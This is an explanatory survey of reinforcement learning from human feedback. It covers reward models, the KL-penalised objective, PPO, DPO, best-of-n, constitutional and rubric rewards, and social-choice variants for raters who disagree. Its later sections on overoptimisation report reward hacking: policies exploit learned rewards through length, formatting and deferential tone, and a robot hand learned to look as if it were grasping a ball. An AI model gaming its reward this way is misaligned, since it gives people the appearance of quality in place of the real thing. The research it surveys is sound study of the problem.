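# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Its Social Variants

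## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce outputs that people judge to be good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each from a rule written by an engineer, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. RLHF replaces that rule with human judgement. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Most RLHF pools these judgements into a single score, as if they all came from one person. Newer methods, called social variants, treat the judges as a group whose members disagree.

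*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The modern form begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed written requests. Developers now also have other sources of reward, but *JudgmentBench* (2026) still describes preference training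 as a standard tool for language models.

### Why approval

The case for training on approval is that people can recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, set a simulated robot the task of doing a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles and velocities, yet almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Specifying good behaviour is even harder in language. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A program could check the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", but there is no right answer to check the poems against, so a preference between them is about the only signal available.

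The two alternatives to training on human judgements both have known faults. An engineer can write the reward by hand, but a hand-written reward usually has loopholes. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Alternatively, people can demonstrate the behaviour for the system to copy, but this requires someone who can do the task well, and the system has trouble outperforming the person it copies. People also do not always act as they would want a machine to act.

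This evidence shows that approval carries information about quality that is hard to get otherwise, but not that approval and quality are the same thing. How much information approval carries depends on who judges and what they can check.

People usually give their judgements as comparisons. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, while comparisons were almost as useful for training.

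### The pipeline

The work of Ouyang and colleagues is a convenient model, because most later systems follow its outline.

The process starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and training the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts produced the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

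The team next collected comparisons from raters, the people whose judgements are used for training or evaluation. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine responses sampled from the team's models. Ranking them all at once saved reading time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. These pairs are not independent, since they share responses and a rater. When the team shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this.

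Developers train the reward model on the comparisons. They start with a language model and replace its final layer, which outputs the next word, with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training the larger reward model could be unstable.

Finally, the policy generates responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 here), the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. No human looks at these responses, which makes the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. The lack of human review also causes most of the problems with RLHF, because the policy ends up producing text unlike anything the raters compared. Developers can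 collect new comparisons on the current policy's output and refit the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did so throughout training in some runs and found that it mattered for summarising articles but not for simpler stylistic tasks.

### From comparisons to scores

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It posits a score for every response and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

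$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The loss to minimise is

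$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores until the total loss stops falling.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another need not mean that the first response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, recommend interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. In practice, developers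 set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The Bradley–Terry model also rests on assumptions about how people choose, and these can be false. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also doesn't account for careless mistakes, because its predicted error rate falls to zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues addressed this last problem by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

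### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to maximise its score. Doing only that tends to go badly, because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which raters gave judgements. RLHF therefore adds a charge for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

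The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the new policy produces, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets the price. A large β means weak optimisation and a policy that stays close to home. (Notation varies in the literature, and some authors write β for the inverse, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

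According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and preserves some variety in the output. In their style experiments, where raters judged only the style of a text, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

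where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substitute the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at its best, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

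Optimal RLHF reweights the base policy, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that the base policy would never give stays at zero probability, however high its reward. Since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, nobody can compute it for a real language model, so the field needs algorithms that approach the solution without computing it.

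### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. Bradley–Terry puts the chance that a rater prefers A at $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The solution above gives the share of A in the trained policy, which depends on β and on where the base policy started:

| β | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
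| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% |

With an even start and β = 1, the policy gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it. This match is a coincidence of the numbers and disappears as β falls, because optimisation then exaggerates the raters' moderate preference. At β = 0.25, the policy gives A 98% of the time, although more than a quarter of the judgements favoured B. It stops short of 100% because always giving A would add 0.018 to the average reward but 0.023 to the penalty.

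The right-hand column shows how the base policy influences the trained policy. If the base policy gave A only one time in ten, then at β = 1 the trained policy still gives the worse response most of the time.

### Three ways to use the comparisons

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this job. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty word by word. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. Training then makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and those that score below it less likely. To prevent large updates from wrecking the policy, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective. Once an update has changed the probability of an action by more than a small set proportion, further change in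 that direction does not improve the objective. Clipping limits the size of each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the base policy. PPO gives developers fine control, but it requires generating new text throughout training and running several large networks at once.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the optimal policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the base policy and the recorded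 comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In the two-response example, DPO gives the same 73% and 98% as the formula. It is much simpler to run than PPO, but it also assumes that one score per response explains everybody's choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better, since an explicit reward model can make better use of scarce data, while DPO is attractive when the policy is flexible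 enough to represent the preferences directly.

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. It samples $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, apply it to the same even split between responses with rewards of 1 and 0. The better response is returned unless all $n$ samples miss it, so its probability is $1 - 1/2^n$, which is 75% with two samples and 98% with six. Only the order of the scores matters, whereas in the KL formula a reward gap of 2 has a far stronger effect than a gap of 1. Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the base policy. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value, and its win rate against the base policy is at most $n/(n+1)$. However, it needs more computation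 at use, since every answer requires $n$ samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that the method is still widely used and prove that, with the right $n$, it is optimal for win rate under mild conditions.

### Rewards that do not come from raters

The objective above works with any $r$, and developers now fill that slot from several sources.

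AI feedback keeps the comparisons but has a model make them instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. Their model first used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, and the team trained it on the revisions. A model then read pairs of responses to such requests and chose the response in each pair that better fitted a given principle. Those choices, mixed with human comparisons on helpfulness, trained an ordinary reward model. This scheme moves human judgement from tens of thousands of comparisons into the wording of a page of text, which gives whoever writes the page a great deal of influence. The team at Anthropic admitted in a footnote that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

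Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented training recipe, applied them as a last stage after imitation and DPO. In its largest model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 30% to 50%, while the score on a mathematics benchmark slipped from 63 to 60. Verifiable rewards then raised the mathematics score to 67 and barely changed the chat score. These results come from one model and one ordering of the stages, so the pattern may not be general.

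Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, lie between the two. A language model marks the response on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, which applies to every prompt, from a rubric, which fits one prompt or one domain. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the marking model, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference reward models as applicable almost anywhere but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but dependent on an outcome that a program can check. There is no such outcome when people disagree about what a good answer is.

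### When raters disagree: the social variants

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Standard RLHF has no step for handling disagreement within such a group. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it assumes raters are interchangeable and conflicting judgements are noisy readings of one shared truth.

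That assumption can hide disagreement between raters. In the worked example, a 73% preference for A might mean that every rater leans mildly towards A and picks it 73 times in 100, or that 73 raters in 100 always want A and the other 27 always want B. In both cases, Bradley–Terry fitting gives a reward gap of 1, and at β = 0.25 the policy answers with A 98% of the time. That is probably fine if everyone leans mildly towards A, but if there are two fixed camps, more than a quarter of the people almost never get the answer they want.

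The social variants of RLHF take feedback from many people and handle their disagreement with an explicit rule or process. They fall into four families, which designers can combine.

**Explicit aggregation rules** come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Ordinary RLHF already contains such a rule, since under ideal conditions Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who first reduce each comparison to a majority vote switch to a different rule, often unintentionally. With methods in this family, developers choose the rule deliberately and state what it guarantees.

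**Group or personal reward models** keep several scores per response. If raters fall into two camps, the developer fits a reward model to each, and can then serve each user from the matching model or look for a policy that both camps would find tolerable. Liu and colleagues describe versions that feed information about the rater directly into the reward model. They also describe a more modest approach that gives each rater a reliability factor. This approach assumes a single correct ordering, so it can represent a careless rater but not a careful one with different values. They argue that when the disagreement is real, the hard problem is deciding what to estimate: an average, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, or some compromise that is robust to all of them.

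**Public deliberation** moves the decision out of the training data. Members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it, and propose or vote on principles, which developers can then apply through AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI. The two camps would argue about what the model should do with such prompts, and any agreement they reached would replace the 73%.

**Bridging** rewards content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other. If raters were split into two fixed camps, neither A nor B would score well, but a third response acceptable to both camps would. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) trains a model on a diverse community's ratings, using a bridging score as the reward. Shan and Shao use the same abbreviation for a method that scores responses against checklists and does not involve communities.

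### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these methods through proofs, laboratory experiments and experiments on people. Proofs establish results for a model of the situation, such as one where Bradley–Terry holds exactly, but do not show how well the model fits. Laboratory experiments often replace the raters with a known reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they used a classifier of product reviews instead of human raters. Researchers can then measure exactly how far the learned reward departs from the true one, but they miss the effects of raters getting tired, flattered or fooled. Experiments on people can include these effects, but usually use paid participants and short tasks.

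Data from deployed assistants covers use at full scale, but it mostly lacks a control group and often comes from the company that built the system. Surveys record what people prefer and how much they differ, but they don't involve training a model. Public trials test whether ordinary citizens can produce usable principles, and only some of these trials then train a model on the result. The largest body of field data on bridging comes from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Because these users rate short notes written by other users, applying the programme's lessons to language model training requires further justification.

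## Experiments that optimise a learned reward

Training a policy to earn a higher learned reward usually improves the quality of its output at first. With further training, the learned reward keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this later stage overoptimisation. The founding experiments, from 2017 to 2022, mostly recorded the initial improvement. They are now of historical interest because their models were far weaker than current ones, but they provided the evidence that established the method.

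### The founding results

Christiano and colleagues chose simulated robot tasks and Atari games that already had a scoring rule, so that they could use it to measure the agent's performance. They hid the score from the agent and let it learn only from raters' choices between clips one or two seconds long. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score.

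The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score, because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and raters rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run. The backflip, which had no built-in score, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

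Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to summarisation, where quality is a matter of judgement. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and measured each policy by how often raters preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after RLHF, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries won 43%. A larger RLHF policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still. Although it was trained only on Reddit, it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

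RLHF made the summaries longer, and length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over imitation. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Comparing summaries took raters thousands of hours, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations for the imitation model. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the comparisons themselves and how much from careful human work of any kind.

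With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the result from one task to written instructions in general. Raters preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters.

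On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did not improve significantly on tests for social bias. Its scores fell on some public benchmarks, including those for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training removed most of that loss without lowering raters' preference for the model.

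### The first signs of decline

In the 2017 experiments, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Stiennon and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They trained a series of policies against one fixed reward model, changing only the KL penalty, and had raters compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the raters' preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, with higher scores going to worse summaries. Optimising ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference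 summaries, failed in the same way, but sooner and at a lower quality, so the learned reward was the better target.

### Measuring the decline with a gold reward

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, since each point requires many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. These were proxies for the gold model, just as a reward model is normally a proxy for human judgement. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and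 tracked the gold score.

They measured optimisation by the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy. The gold score, counted from zero at the base policy, followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly quality rises at first and $b$ how strongly the decline sets in. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a score of $a^2/4b$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it looks like this:

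| Samples, n | KL divergence | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and the damage appears only after a very large number. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinite slope, but it fitted better than the alternatives the team tried.

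Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods. The methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.

Larger reward models made the decline milder. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while $b$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a small fall in $b$ moves the peak much further out. If $a = 1$ and $b$ falls from a third to a quarter, the peak is 2.7 times as far out and the score there roughly doubles.

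More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but the performance of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

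Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy producing text outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better within that range, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy would explain disappointing gains but not a decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, on average half of any increase in the proxy score comes from the gold reward, so quality still rises with the proxy score.

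### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help but produced no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They use a simplified model to work out how far a policy should move from the base policy when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In this model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.

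Two separate limits apply to the gain. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards can improve the average reward by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. The data sets the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could only pick the best of them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. Together these give

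$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL budget $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation gains nothing, so the number of comparisons must grow exponentially with $K$ for a larger budget to help. If one response in a hundred is relevant to a prompt, making full use of a budget of 6 requires at least about 20,000 comparisons, a budget of 7 requires 55,000 and a budget of 10 requires 1.1 million. The procedure that Aouad and colleagues use to prove that gains of this order are achievable needs closer to the square of these numbers.

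Their experiment repeats the gold-reward design at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ of these pairs, with $M$ ranging from 600 to the full set. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The pattern held when the team added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

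The returns to data are therefore poor, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. The exact shape is less certain, because plain $\log M$ fits about as well for the smallest proxy and the square root fits better only for the larger ones. The theorem also limits the gain but does not derive the fall beyond the peak. The team located each peak from the gold score, which a developer cannot do. They did not test the law on human preferences or on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

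### Stopping early, refreshing the data and combining reward models

The usual protection is the KL penalty, which, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prevents extreme overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it does this only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner but didn't change the gold score at any given distance. Both the penalty and early stopping require someone to choose how far to optimise, and in their set-up the two had much the same effect, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

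Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause, because the reward model then learns from text that the current policy produces. If the distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model at each and the same coefficients, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d\log k$. A second round would add $0.69\,bd$, a third $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth $0.29\,bd$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold reward. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise, and no variant eliminated overoptimisation.

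An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different data. Training can use their average score, or a more cautious score that penalises responses the models rate differently. Researchers hope that a response overrated by one model will not be overrated by the rest. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in 2017, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea in the gold-reward setting. Ensembles are appealing because they do not require a bigger reward model, which developers may not be able to get, since reward models start from existing language models that are expensive to train.

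How much an ensemble helps depends on how different its members are. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust to optimisation when each member is pretrained (initially trained on raw text) separately than when all members share one pretrained model and differ only in later training. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors, which averaging cannot remove.

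Disagreement within an ensemble has been less useful for deciding which comparisons to collect. In 2017, choosing queries this way worsened performance on some tasks, and Gleave and Irving found it no better than choosing at random in a 2022 experiment cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The gold-reward experiments all define quality as whatever the gold model scores highly. The argument for this simplification is that a small proxy imitating a large gold model resembles a large reward model imitating human judgement, which is more complicated still, though the resemblance has limits.

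The gold model is itself an imperfect model of human preferences. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) had an accuracy of 75.2% on held-out preference data. More importantly, a gold model reproduces the raters' mistakes, and the experiments treat those mistakes as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those raters' choices would have scored this behaviour as a success.

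A gold model also ranks responses in one consistent order, unlike a group of raters who disagree. When the gold model and the proxies belong to the same model family, as in the 2022 experiments, they probably share some errors, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

The general shape of the curve is better supported than its numbers, because Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human raters. Finding the peak for a given product and set of users requires those users' judgements.

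### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO also suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss respectively. They ran each method at seven values of β, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge to measure how often the resulting summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

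Under all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the base policy, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the points well. With a weak KL constraint, the policies often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model under IPO showed little or no decline. GPT-4 replaces human judges here and has its own biases, but it is at least independent of the training data.

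Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which constrains how the policy ranks the recorded responses but puts little constraint on the probability of other text.

Early stopping is difficult because the metrics developers normally watch during training don't show when to stop. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of the summaries and either the training loss or how accurately the policy ranked the comparisons. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports pairs of DPO runs with different settings that reached almost identical losses on held-out data, within 0.005 of each other in the main experiment, even though one policy had moved three to four times as far from the base policy in KL divergence as the other. On another dataset, the ratio reached ten.

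*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines DPO with a pessimistic ensemble and proves that the resulting method is robust without needing to know how the training responses were generated. Such a proof covers errors that come from too little data, but a robust method would still learn the wrong preference if the raters consistently held it.

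### Length bias

Length is the best-documented trait that policies learn to exploit. Raters often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, the reward model learns this association, and optimisation amplifies any trait that correlates with a higher learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues observed a reward model's bias towards length directly. They had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. It did so 83% of the time overall, close to the 84% for a separate group of human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

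In chat, longer responses may account for most of RLHF's apparent success. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on response length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation. The language models that act as judges in tests of chat quality also favour long answers. When AlpacaEval, one such test, was corrected for length, the agreement between its rankings and those of a large public arena where people vote rose from 0.94 to 0.98. In the 2020 summaries, by contrast, the team had limited length from the start, and two thirds of the lead over imitation remained after correcting for length.

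Removing the bias has proved difficult. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length in a standard reward model. The best debiasing method it compared reduced this only to 0.47. Some correlation is legitimate, since a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one.

The bias does not always favour length, either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems and varied whether the correct one was concise or verbose. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the correct solution. The last column shows the results for the verbose condition after the researchers nulled the length signal inside the model.

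| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Verbose, length signal nulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, seems to have relied almost entirely on length, and without that signal it did no better than chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias and score correct solutions lower for being wordy. Perhaps their developers overcorrected for the old bias, though the table alone is not enough to establish that.

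Correcting for length can also shift the problem elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO and still saw overoptimisation, possibly worse than before. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) claims more generally that correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A single score cannot capture everything that people care about, and it tends to reflect surface traits such as length, formatting and a deferential tone. These are easier for a policy to produce than better content, so when one no longer raises the score, the policy can still raise it through the others.

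### Loss of variety

Models commonly lose variety during preference training, an effect that researchers call mode collapse. A rater who compares two responses cannot see whether the model would give the same response to everyone, so pairwise approval does not reward variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF makes a model's responses more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts.

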